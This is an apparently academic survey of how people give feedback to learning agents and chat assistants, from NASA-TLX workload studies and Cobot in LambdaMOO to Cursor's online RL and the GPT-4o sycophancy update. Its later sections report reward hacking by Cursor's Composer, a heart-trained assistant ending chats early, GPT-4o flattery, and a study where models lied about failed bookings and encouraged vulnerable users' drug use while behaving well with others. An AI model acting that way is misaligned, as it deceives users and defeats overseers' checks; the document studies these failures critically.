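The main task for Coroiu and colleagues' participants was sorting crates, and feedback was an extra. In *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback*, Mathewson and Pilarski (2017) studied what happens when the main task and feedback compete. Thirteen people helped a simulated robot learn to move its left arm in time with its right. In one condition, they only pressed keys to give reward and punishment. In another, they also had to steer by flexing and relaxing a wrist, using an armband that detected the movements.

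The paper's abstract says that people gave less feedback when they also had to adjust their wrist. They made fewer presses in total, but the difference between the conditions was not statistically significant. The timing is clearer evidence, because feedback dropped noticeably when the robot's arm began to move and participants had to adjust their wrist, then picked up again once the arm was steady. Several participants said it was hard to concentrate on both tasks.

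A fall in feedback can mean that the person is busy, rather than satisfied, lastingly tired or convinced that feedback is futile. Someone steering a robot through a doorway may stop giving feedback just when the robot most needs it, then start again a few seconds later. A designer who looks only at session totals would miss this pause.

### What people are asked to do

Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021), in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, compared four kinds of feedback with 144 paid online participants. Half of them taught an agent to land a spacecraft between two flags, and the other half taught one to caption photographs. Everyone answered five questions of each kind:

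- giving a demonstration, by flying the craft or typing a caption;
- judging one example with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down;
- choosing the better of two examples;
- marking the best part of a flight, or the part of a photograph that best justified a caption.

People found marking the best part hardest in both tasks. It took them the longest, and they said it took more effort and was more frustrating and more needlessly complicated than anything else. Choosing between two landings took longer than judging one or flying the craft, and people said it took more effort than judging one.

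People rated demonstrations among the easiest types of feedback to give. The researchers had expected people to struggle more when they had more possible responses to choose from, and a demonstration has by far the most. Perhaps people found demonstrations easy because they don't consider every possible flight before they steer. Participants who landed the spacecraft ranked demonstrations first, while those who captioned photographs ranked them third, after thumbs and comparisons. People don't always like the easiest type of feedback best, and landing a spacecraft is more fun than typing captions.

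Koppol and colleagues also measured mental load less directly. While answering, participants had to press a key whenever a coloured circle turned pink, since a busier mind should react more slowly. In the captioning task, people reacted fastest during the activity they rated as hardest and found most frustrating, so a designer who relied on reaction times would have chosen that format. The researchers suggest that participants spent so long marking photographs that they had more chances to notice the circle.

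#### Comparisons for people with paralysis

Effort matters most to people who find every response physically difficult. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) studied ten adults with partial or complete paralysis from causes such as spinal cord injury and stroke. The participants watched recordings of a robot preparing for a meal in a kitchen and gave their preferences for how fast it should move, how often it should announce what it was doing and how far away it should stay. Each participant used three methods, in varying order: a questionnaire, comparisons between pairs of settings, and spoken or typed comments in their own words.

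The questionnaire took 4 minutes and 10 seconds on average, and the comments took 6 minutes and 16 seconds. Participants had completed only about 41 of the 153 comparisons in a full set when the researchers stopped them after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. At that pace, the full set would have taken almost two hours.

Participants rated comments as less work than comparisons on every NASA-TLX factor. Shankar and colleagues plot these scores without listing the figures, and they call the reduction significant without reporting a statistical test. Comments also scored better than the questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand and perceived performance, but slightly worse on effort and frustration. The researchers attribute the worse scores to one participant who had done the comparisons immediately before the comments and was still exhausted. Without that person, comments scored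 better on effort and frustration too. Excluding one of ten participants after seeing the scores is a weak basis for a claim about the whole group, but the case suggests that fatigue from one way of giving feedback can make an easier one feel hard.

The study is strong evidence against asking people with severe motor impairments to compare every possible pair, but weaker evidence against comparisons in general. Participants spent 30 minutes on comparisons and about six on comments, so the scores reflect the length of the task as well as its format. An algorithm that selects the most useful pairs would need fewer comparisons, although Shankar and colleagues believe even those would be too many for this group.

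The researchers also did not test whether comments led to better robot behaviour than the other methods. A language model turned each person's comments into rules, 42 in total for the ten participants, and the participants largely approved of the results. This shows that the comments contained useful information, but a four-minute questionnaire might have worked just as well. The researchers' main objection to questionnaires is that someone has to write a new one for every robot and task, which burdens the designer rather than the user.

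#### Ratings and numbers

Kharyal and colleagues used NASA-TLX to measure the workload of the eight people who rated recordings for their method, R4. Each person gave 100 ratings for a simulated robot in one or both of two tasks. The overall workload averaged 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, or about 18 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Factor | Average score (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Mental demand | 2.29 |
| Physical demand | 1.57 |
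| Feeling hurried | 1.71 |
| Effort | 2.29 |
| Insecurity | 1.29 |
| Success (higher is better) | 4.86 |

People found rating easy but weren't especially confident that they had done it well. The study didn't compare ratings with any other kind of feedback, so the scores can't show that ratings are less work than preferences. Kharyal and colleagues cite earlier research that did find this. They also point out that a person must watch two recordings to give one preference. Giving 100 responses therefore requires watching 100 recordings for ratings and 200 for preferences.

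In one study, offering more grades added almost no time to the rating task. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, showed 90 online workers 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half the workers rated each clip "good" or "bad", and the other half rated it from 0 to 10. The first group finished in 29 minutes and 22 seconds, and the second in 29 minutes and 56 seconds.

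The researchers conclude that choosing numbers didn't add much effort. But they gave no workload questionnaire, and watching the clips took everyone the same ten minutes, so the total time is only a rough measure of effort. Participants can also save effort by choosing carelessly.

Yu and colleagues checked for carelessness by repeating the first 100 clips as the last 100. With "good" or "bad" ratings, people gave the same answer 76.3% of the time. With numbers, they gave exactly the same answer 25.2% of the time, came within 1 point 58.2% of the time, and came within 2 points 77.7% of the time. The 77.7% arguably shows more consistency than the 76.3%, because someone choosing at random would repeat a "good" or "bad" half the time but land within 2 points of an earlier number only about 40% of the time. Numbers are noisy, but they still hold information that a two-option rating loses. When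 the researchers rescaled the numbers to allow for each person's habits, a robot learned more from them than from the "good" and "bad" answers.

Most people's standards also drifted within that half hour. For 74 of the 90 participants, the average answer to the same clips rose or fell by more than 5% of the scale, which is half a point for those who gave numbers. Participants had to answer every clip to finish, so the number of responses couldn't show a loss of interest. Tiredness might explain part of the drift, or people may have learned what to expect from the robot.

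#### Judging groups

Another way to reduce users' work is to collect more information from each judgement. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that displays all of an agent's recent behaviour as a branching chart. The user picks two groups of similar recordings and says which is better, and the software turns that judgement into many preferences.

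Ten people who work with reinforcement learning used this tool and an ordinary one that showed a pair at a time, for 21 minutes each, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to hop to the right. They produced 86.7% more preferences with groups than with pairs, and 10.8% were wrong, compared with 12.8% for pairs. The agents trained with groups scored 61% higher on average, but with only ten participants the researchers could not claim statistical significance.

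The experts rated the pairwise tool easier to use, though. One called it "less cognitively demanding", while another found it "slightly boring and repetitive". Kompatscher and colleagues did not use NASA-TLX, so we don't know how much harder the group tool was to use. They recommend the group tool for people who are well trained and concentrating, and every participant first had 30 minutes of training with both tools. Owners of household robots are unlikely to do that much training to teach a robot a simple chore.

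#### Correcting instead of controlling

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning*, Islam, Das and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of teaching a team of five simulated drones to defend an airport. Participants first controlled all five drones themselves for 30 to 40 attempts. Later they watched drones that had already learned the task, and stepped in only to correct them. They rated correcting as less work than controlling on every NASA-TLX factor except physical demand, with the clearest differences in mental demand, frustration and effort.

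This is plausible, since a person who intervenes now and then makes fewer decisions than one who flies five drones. But everyone did the correcting second, when they already knew the task, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The larger problem is that only 11 of the 30 people who agreed to take part both taught the drones and completed the questionnaire. If the other 19 left because the task was tiring or dull, the scores leave out the people who found it most burdensome.

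### Burden per response and per unit of information

Feedback that takes little time per response can still take a lot of time in total if the agent needs many responses to learn. In the paralysis study, one comparison took about 44 seconds and a complete set of comments took 376 seconds. But covering every pair required 153 comparisons, which would take about 18 times as long as the comments.

The virtual-reality experiment allows a more exact calculation. A response that the agent could have predicted tells it very little. The most that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can convey, on average, is its entropy,

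H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

where p is the share of thumbs-ups. For prompted participants, p was 0.93, so each response could carry at most 0.37 bits. For unprompted participants, p was 0.78, and the limit was 0.76 bits. Suppose that every response took 5 seconds in both groups.

| | Prompted | Unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Responses per person | 9.22 | 5.24 |
| Time per response | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
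| Total time | 46 seconds | 26 seconds |
| Most information per response | 0.37 bits | 0.76 bits |
| Most information per session | 3.4 bits | 4.0 bits |
| Least time per bit | 13.7 seconds | 6.6 seconds |

The burden per response is the same for both groups, but if both came equally close to their limits, prompted participants spent at least twice as long per bit. They gave more responses, but not enough to make up for how predictable those responses were.

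These are upper limits. The true amounts could be much lower, because someone who tossed a coin for every response would score a full bit each time while telling the robot nothing. The link with perceived safety suggests that the unprompted responses were more than noise. But volunteered feedback is a skewed sample, so the robot can't use it to estimate how often it gets too close.

When a researcher knows the right answers, errors can be taken into account. If both answers to a comparison are equally likely beforehand and a person is wrong with probability e, each preference carries

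1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e) bits.

With Kompatscher and colleagues' error rates, each preference provides 0.45 bits of information with the pairwise tool and 0.51 bits with the group tool. An expert who produces 100 preferences in 21 minutes with pairs would provide about 45 bits, or one bit every 28 seconds. In the same 21 minutes, the expert would produce about 187 preferences with groups, providing about 95 bits, or one bit every 13 seconds. Groups are the better choice unless a minute with the group tool feels more than twice as burdensome as a minute with pairs.

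That calculation overstates the advantage of groups because it assumes that every preference gives the agent new information. If two groups each contain five nearly identical recordings, the software can generate many preferences that carry much the same information. Counting preferences, like counting responses, can therefore overstate how much a design collects. In simulations where Kompatscher and colleagues held the number of preferences fixed, agents did worse with groups selected by an algorithm than with single pairs. When the simulated user selected the groups, agents did slightly but not significantly better than with pairs. The groups' advantage in bits per minute disappears if more than about half of their preferences are redundant.

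### Why one session is not enough

A low workload score after one session shows only that the task wasn't demanding that day, not that people would keep doing it for weeks. An owner's decision to correct her robot depends on the burden of making the correction, how often the mistake will recur and how likely the correction is to work. NASA-TLX can help estimate only the first of these. Suppose pressing the button to correct the robot always imposes a burden of 0.5, and each mistake imposes a burden of 1. In the first week, a press has a 50% chance of preventing ten mistakes, so its expected benefit is 5 and she presses. A month later, the remaining mistakes are rare and earlier corrections have had little effect, so a press has a 20% chance of preventing two mistakes. Its expected benefit is now 0.4, which is less than the burden of pressing, so she stops. Her workload score for pressing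 the button could be identical in both weeks.

The burden can also rise even if the task stays the same. A prompt takes as many seconds to answer in the fourth week as on the first day, but the novelty has gone, and the prompt may arrive while the user is carrying a hot pan. A questionnaire at the end of a session records one overall impression of a short period that the participant had set aside for the study, but the designer of a home robot needs to know about all the prompts that arrive when the owner had planned to do something else.

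Most of these studies also left out the benefit of giving feedback. Yu and colleagues, Koppol and colleagues, and Kharyal and colleagues collected responses to prepared or recorded examples, so participants' feedback couldn't improve the examples that followed. The virtual-reality experiment used a live robot, but it didn't learn. Participants were willing to finish because they had agreed to or were paid. Giving everyone the same task helps researchers measure effort, but this design removes an ordinary user's reason to continue. Users might accept a higher workload than any of these participants reported if they see the robot improve, or give up on a task they rated as effortless if they don't.

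A longer study could use workload scores to help distinguish three explanations for falling feedback: fatigue, satisfaction and futility. Participants would complete NASA-TLX for the same kind of prompt each week, and the researchers would record the share of prompts they answered and the number of mistakes the robot still made. If people answer fewer prompts while their workload scores rise, fatigue is a plausible cause. If the scores stay low, the number of mistakes can help distinguish satisfaction from futility. The researchers would also have to contact people who had stopped answering, because they would never see a questionnaire that appears only after a completed response.

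## Chat communities and chat assistants that learn from their users

Outside the laboratory, people can stop taking part whenever they like. In May 2000, researchers released a learning agent into an online community whose members could teach it, ignore it or leave. People who use today's chat assistants have the same freedom, but much of what the assistants learn from them comes from messages and edits that users didn't intend as teaching.

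### Cobot

LambdaMOO was a text-based virtual world laid out as a mansion, in which each room was also a chat channel. Cobot was a program that logged in like any other user and spent most of its time in the Living Room, usually with five to twenty people. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe in *Cobot* how the program learned from anyone who rewarded or punished it between 10 May and 10 October 2000.

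People already had a reason to talk to Cobot before the learning version. According to *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006), it already answered questions about who talked to whom, and users competed to rank high on its list of playmates. The learning version added nine actions that Cobot could take unprompted. It could stay silent, start a topic in one of four ways, start one of two kinds of "roll call" (a word game in which people who agree with a phrase join in), comment on the mood of the room, or introduce two users to each other.

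Cobot chose one of these every few minutes. Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time, and Cobot also counted gestures that people already used, such as "hug" and "spank", as weaker versions of the same signals. Any feedback that arrived before the next action counted towards the current one. This caused some errors, because Cobot still answered people who spoke to it, and a hug for a good answer counted towards its last unprompted action instead.

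In five months Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, and 3,171 of them (about 5%) drew at least one reward or punishment. Isbell and colleagues call each such action a feedback event.

| Feedback events given | Users | Share of the 254 trainers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 or fewer | 218 | 85.8% |
| 21 to 49 | 21 | 8.3% |
| 50 or more | 15 | 5.9% |

User M alone gave 594 feedback events, or 18.7% of the total, and User S gave 69. Even if the other 13 people in the top group gave only 50 each, the 15 gave 1,313, or 41%. The 254 include only people who gave feedback at least once. Isbell and colleagues don't say how many others watched Cobot without responding, so the share of its audience that took part was lower than these figures suggest.

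#### A separate value function for each user

Cobot learned a separate *value function*, a prediction of the return from each action, for every user who trained it. It then chose its actions from a mixture of the policies for the people in the room.

Isbell and colleagues had three reasons for learning a separate function for each user. People's tastes differ, so it matters who is present. Learning also had to be fast, because they expected users who saw no effect from their training to "quickly lose interest". Separate functions need less data than a single function that tracks which of 250 people are in the room. Finally, they didn't want a few enthusiasts to decide how Cobot treated everybody. With one shared function, User M's feedback would have counted for as much as that of 30 people who gave 20 events each.

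But mixing policies also makes each person's influence harder to see. User M liked roll calls, and the policy Cobot learned for M chose one of the two roll calls with a probability of 0.99. An untrained policy would choose one with a probability of 2/9. If M is in the room with four people who have no trained preferences, and Cobot simply averages the five policies, the probability of a roll call is (0.99 + 4 × 2/9) ÷ 5, or about 38%. Another trainer, User P, followed Cobot to its own room, where it was generally alone, and trained it there, so P's policy wasn't mixed with anyone else's.

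#### Why the reward fell

Cobot's average reward fell, although average reward normally rises when reinforcement learning works. People also gave less total feedback per action, counting rewards and punishments alike, so they weren't just switching from praise to criticism. Meanwhile, Cobot was learning what its keenest trainers wanted. It learned that User M liked roll calls and that User S liked comments on the mood of the room, which it chose for S with a probability of 0.38, compared with 0.11 for an untrained policy. When either user came in, Cobot's behaviour shifted towards that user's preferences.

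Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that users' tastes changed. LambdaMOO's users prized novelty, so something they enjoyed could irritate them a few months later. The second is that satisfied users give less feedback, since someone who likes what Cobot does has no need to keep rewarding it or to punish an occasional mistake. To support the second explanation, they note that M and S gave less and less feedback even though Cobot had learned their preferences.

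This fits the idea that the trainers were satisfied, but the evidence comes from only two people, M and S, who may instead have visited less often. The graph's horizontal axis runs to about 60,000 actions, so it must include actions that Cobot took while M or S was away. A trainer who visited half as often would appear to give less feedback even if they responded just as often when present. Isbell and colleagues could have checked this for M, because they knew when M was in the room and compared Cobot's behaviour with and without M there.

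Satisfaction poorly explains why most of the other trainers stopped giving feedback. Cobot's policies for the vast majority stayed close to random, partly because these users had given it too little to learn from. Someone who rewarded ten actions and saw no change had good reason to think feedback was futile, but stopping ensured that Cobot would never learn their preferences. These trainers may just as easily have had no strong preferences and typed "reward" a few times out of curiosity. Isbell and colleagues didn't report asking them.

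### How often people rate a chat assistant

Chat assistants have far more users than LambdaMOO, but explicit ratings are much rarer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of the Meta AI chatbot gave a Love reaction, a heart added by pressing and holding a reply, to about 0.1% of its messages. At that rate, someone who receives ten replies a day leaves one heart every 100 days on average. Cobot's rate was 50 times higher, but that figure includes punishments, and several people could respond to the same action.

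Other figures are hard to find. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training ChatGPT on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data but does not include how often users rate replies. Neither company's account gives the share of users who ever rate a reply, or shows whether people rate less the longer they use the assistant. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether the 0.1% comes from many people who each react once or from a few enthusiasts like User M.

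Han and colleagues report that hearts cluster in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which people bond with the AI, and that people often use them to end a chat warmly. A model that learns from hearts therefore learns mostly about these conversations, and very little about what people want when they ask for a spreadsheet formula.

People who react are also somewhat more likely to come back. Among new users, a first-day share of hearts that was 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. If half of users would otherwise return, 8% higher odds means about 52%. The researchers controlled for some differences between users, such as the number of first-day prompts, but people who liked the product from the start would both leave hearts and return. The result links ratings to continued use of the product, but doesn't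 show whether the people who returned kept rating.

Some researchers estimate satisfaction from the conversation itself. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to study conversations up to July 2025. They found that good interactions were becoming more common, according to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). National Review quotes their finding that requests for information or advice scored higher than requests to produce something, both with the classifier and in users' direct feedback.

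The agreement with direct feedback is reassuring, because the labels themselves are shaky. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a critique of the study, points out that human annotators who judged the quality of interactions had an agreement score, κ, of only 0.13. This score is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

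If two annotators would agree half the time by chance, a κ of 0.13 means they agreed 56.5% of the time. A classifier can still detect a trend across millions of messages if its errors stay the same from month to month. But users may write differently as they get used to an assistant, which would change the errors too.

### Learning from follow-up messages

People who never touch a rating button still react to answers. *Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback* (2024) looks for explicit cues in the user's next message, such as "thank you", "that's wrong" or a rephrased question. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), another version of the same paper, reports more than 170,000 examples of such feedback. It also finds more feedback in newer conversations, but the older and newer chats come from different collections, with different people using different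 models, so the comparison can't show whether any one person gave more feedback over time.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* gives a more detailed count, for which a language model sorted the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT.

| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Another attempt, with feedback | 26.51% |
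| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.77% |
| Praise or satisfaction | 1.25% |

Corrections and clarifications are about 21 times as common as praise. After the fifth turn of a conversation, they make up 83% of users' messages. People who got what they wanted early have mostly left by then, so this figure doesn't show that most long conversations go badly from the start. The users who remain need a usable answer, whether or not they expect the model to learn from their corrections.

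#### From a message to a number

*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) shows how simple the conversion can be. Its assistant stores what it has learned about a user's preferences and retrieves relevant parts of it when answering. After each answer, the software scores the user's next message in four steps:

1. Words such as "incorrect" or "redo" contribute −1, and words such as "thanks" or "continue" contribute up to +1.
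2. If the new message has little in common with what came before (a similarity below 0.2), the software shrinks the score, since the user may have moved on to something else.
3. It limits the result to between −1 and 1.
4. It compares the score with the user's own running average, and gives it less weight if the retrieved memory probably had little to do with the reaction. A positive score gets a weight of 0.6 if the memory was relevant and 0.3 if not.

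An update proportional to weight × (score − average) has these properties. Suppose a user who rarely comments has an average of 0 and writes "thanks" after an answer that used a relevant memory. With a weight of 0.6 and a score of 1, the update is 0.6 × (1 − 0) = 0.6. For a user who thanks the assistant for nearly everything and has an average of 0.9, it is 0.6 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.06. Subtracting the running average thus keeps polite people from having more influence than blunt ones.

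The word list is cruder. "Continue" may be praise, or it may mean that the answer broke off halfway. Researchers took one message, about continuing from step 17, as both praise and complaint. The method also treats it as a good sign when a user carries on without repeating a preference, so it cannot distinguish a user who is finally getting shorter answers from one who asked for them four times and gave up.

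#### From a message to a better answer

Turning a user's complaint into a numerical score discards most of its content. In the first of two methods in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a language model instead uses the complaint to rewrite the answer. If a user replies "Could you provide more details?", the model writes a more detailed version. The software then pairs the rewrite with the original, marks the rewrite as preferred, and adds a short summary of the user's preferences drawn from earlier conversations.

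The model trains on these pairs by Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. Let d⁺ be the logarithm of how many times more likely the model is to produce the rewrite than it was before training, and d⁻ the same quantity for the original answer. Training minimises

−ln σ(β(d⁺ − d⁻)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

and β sets how strongly each pair counts. Before training, d⁺ and d⁻ are both 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the rewrite becomes twice as likely and the original half as likely, d⁺ − d⁻ is ln 4. With β = 1, σ is then 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

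The second method is for requests that got no follow-up. The model writes 64 answers, and a reward model scores each one using the summary of the user's preferences. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers become the pair. What a user said in earlier chats can therefore influence which answers are chosen, even if they gave no feedback on this request.

In a comparison by ten people, answers from the two trained models beat those of the untrained model 72.6% and 74.0% of the time. But the raw feedback was very noisy. When the researchers trained on all the rewrites, the score on their user-based test rose by only 2.5 points. It rose by 23.4 points when they first used reward models to remove poor rewrites.

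The researchers count signals "misaligned with common expectations" as one kind of noise to filter out. Some of these signals will be jokes or abuse, but others may come from people who sincerely want something unusual. Those people's corrections have no effect on the next model, and they aren't told.

Training on data from 1,268 users also worked better than training on a similar amount from ten users. A few devoted trainers gave Cobot much of its feedback, and their own policies changed most. A general-purpose assistant gains more from many people who each correct it a few times. Losing any one person then does less damage, but each person also has less reason to think their feedback matters.

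### Learning from edits and acceptances

A programmer's reaction to a suggestion is easier to interpret than a remark. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has a feature called Tab that predicts the programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. Pressing the Tab key accepts it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company turns these key presses into reward. In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, one that the programmer doesn't accept earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the probability of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

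0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model learns to make a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance. The −0.25 plays the same part as the cost of a question in an assistance game, since it charges the model for interrupting.

The training method needs reactions to the current version of the model, because reactions to an older version don't show what people think of the new one's suggestions. Cursor therefore releases a version and collects the data for the next training step within one and a half to two hours. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* breaks a similar loop into three parts. One collects requests, responses and decisions to accept or reject, another computes rewards from the decisions, and the third updates the model.

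The new Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate is 28% higher, so the number of accepted suggestions barely changes (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If programmers used to accept 25 of every 100 suggestions and reject 75, they would now accept about 25 of 79 and reject 54, getting the same help with 28% fewer unwanted suggestions. The number of responses falls by 21% only because the model makes fewer suggestions.

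A programmer may press Tab to accept a suggestion and delete it a minute later, so acceptance doesn't prove that the suggestion was good. For Composer, a model that carries out longer coding tasks, the company also tracks whether edits stay in the code and whether users send dissatisfied follow-ups. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from use of the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it for new faults and releases it.

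In a comparison between versions, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. These gains are small, and the researchers describe the training signal as noisy enough to need large batches of data. Complaints probably fell because the assistant improved, not because users gave up complaining, since lasting edits also rose. Both versions were also in use over the same period, so general fatigue should have affected them about equally.

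The model also learned to get reward without being useful. At first, the company discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The number of edits began to fall steeply, and the company changed the reward. Unlike REVOIR, Composer was not penalized for needless questions, so the burden fell entirely on users.

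Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours before anyone looks at the result. Users will then give feedback less often, but on complete pieces of work.

#### What these systems make of silence

| System | What earns a reward | How the system treats no reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Cobot | "Reward" or a friendly gesture | As no reward or punishment |
| Han and colleagues' reward model | A heart | As a negative example |
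| *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* | Thanks or "continue" | As a good sign, if the user carries on without complaint |
| Cursor Tab | An accepted suggestion | As a rejection |

Counting a missing reaction as a negative example makes sense for Tab, because a programmer who wants a suggestion has to press a key to accept it. But chatbot users get the full benefit of an answer without reacting to it. Users gave a heart to one reply in a thousand, so nearly all of the negative examples in Han and colleagues' data must come from people who were content, indifferent or unaware of the button.

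### When approval becomes the reward

Han and colleagues used their data to find out what happens when a company trains an assistant to earn hearts from users. They built a training set of a million replies, 10% of which had received a heart, compared with about one in 1,000 normally. They then trained a reward model on this set to predict the chance that a reply would receive a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the model's average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts.

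They then trained three versions of a larger model on a mixture of rewards. In all three, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
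| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

An extra 28% is about 280 more hearts per million replies. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may send dozens.

The assistant became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and started saying goodbye too early. People often leave a heart as they end a chat, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Users were marking the end of a pleasant conversation, but training rewarded the goodbye itself, and the model learned to say it before the conversation was over. In one case, the most heavily trained version answered a string of gibberish messages with one goodbye after another. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

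#### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a more public failure when it released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT, which had around 500 million weekly users. By OpenAI's account, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began a full withdrawal of the update that took about a day.

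The GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. This is good evidence that rewarding approval can contribute to flattery, but it doesn't isolate the cause, because the update also changed how the model used its memory of past chats and added newer data. OpenAI also presented its explanation as an early assessment.

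Before the release, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test designed to detect flattery, and it released the update because of the users' response. The company had relied partly on approval both to train the model and to check it, so a fault that pleases people in the moment could pass both stages.

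Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder with real users, because they are trying to get things done. The argument is strongest where failure is obvious, such as when code won't run. Someone who asks whether to quit a job and is told that it's a brave decision may press thumbs-up and not find out for months that the advice was bad.

#### Targeting the people who can be swayed

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained a language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user asked the assistant to make a travel booking, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to earn a poor rating, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.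 In another, users tempted by drugs or violence approved of encouragement, so the model learned to encourage them. The model had already been through ordinary safety training, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training on the ratings.

The behavior also appeared when only 2% of the simulated users were open to such influence. The model identified them from cues in their background and behaved well with everyone else. This targeting increases approval. Suppose 98% of users approve only of honest advice and 2% only of encouragement. Giving everyone honest advice gets 98% approval, giving everyone encouragement gets 2%, and giving each group what it approves of gets 100%. The company would see approval rise by two points, and an inspector who read 50 conversations at random would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

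To reduce manipulation, Williams and colleagues tried adding safety examples to the training and using another language model to filter out bad conversations. Both helped in some settings, but filtering sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

These results show what training on approval can produce, but they don't measure how often it does so in products. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble and used language models to supply the ratings. They made the vulnerable users easy to identify by giving them backgrounds that implied they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and they describe one of their four settings as unrealistic. Still, the incentive is the same one that leads a robot to hide a broken mug, and it exists in any setting where some people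 approve of what harms them and the model can work out who they are.

### Feedback that people don't know they are giving

LambdaMOO's users could type "reward" and know what it was for, but it is less clear whether ChatGPT's users know what their ratings do. In a forum thread titled *What's the purpose of thumbs up/down feedback?*, one person answers that the buttons aren't directly used for training and exist to make customers feel good. One undated thread can't show what most people believe, but at least this user thought rating was futile. OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update shows that ratings were part of the training reward by then.

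Follow-up messages are an even less clear case of cooperation. When someone tells an assistant "that's wrong", they are cooperating with it on the current answer. The person wants the answer to be right, the assistant revises it, and each responds to the other. Training a later model on the message is a second use that benefits someone else, and the person may not know about it. Of the three senses of cooperation, only the division of work clearly applies to that second use, as was the case for the person who thought she was filling in an attitude survey.

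A defender of the practice could reply that users give up nothing, because their messages take no extra effort and a better model serves them. This argument is most convincing for a tool like Cursor, where a programmer's reactions can inform a new version the same day and the company's measure of success, code that people keep, is close to what the programmer wants. It is weaker for a chatbot that learns to collect hearts. A user's warm goodbye helps train that chatbot to end conversations early, and the user has no chance to explain that the goodbye didn't mean they wanted this.

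Cobot's designers faced a small version of this problem. People had been hugging Cobot before it could learn from hugs, and some may have kept doing so without thinking about its training. But the researchers also took steps to address consent. One of them spent months in LambdaMOO and discussed the idea of such an agent with its users before introducing it. Users could opt out of Cobot's social statistics, and anyone could temporarily silence it.

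*Constraining Participation* (2024) examines ChatGPT's feedback features and argues that collecting preferences better isn't enough. It calls for companies to discuss what their models are for with the groups those models affect. Users can give a thumbs-down to show that an answer was bad, but they can't use it to say that an assistant shouldn't be giving that kind of advice at all.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* predicts that users would give more feedback if they knew that models learned from it, but doesn't test this. Some people might instead withhold feedback, or exaggerate their complaints to have more influence.

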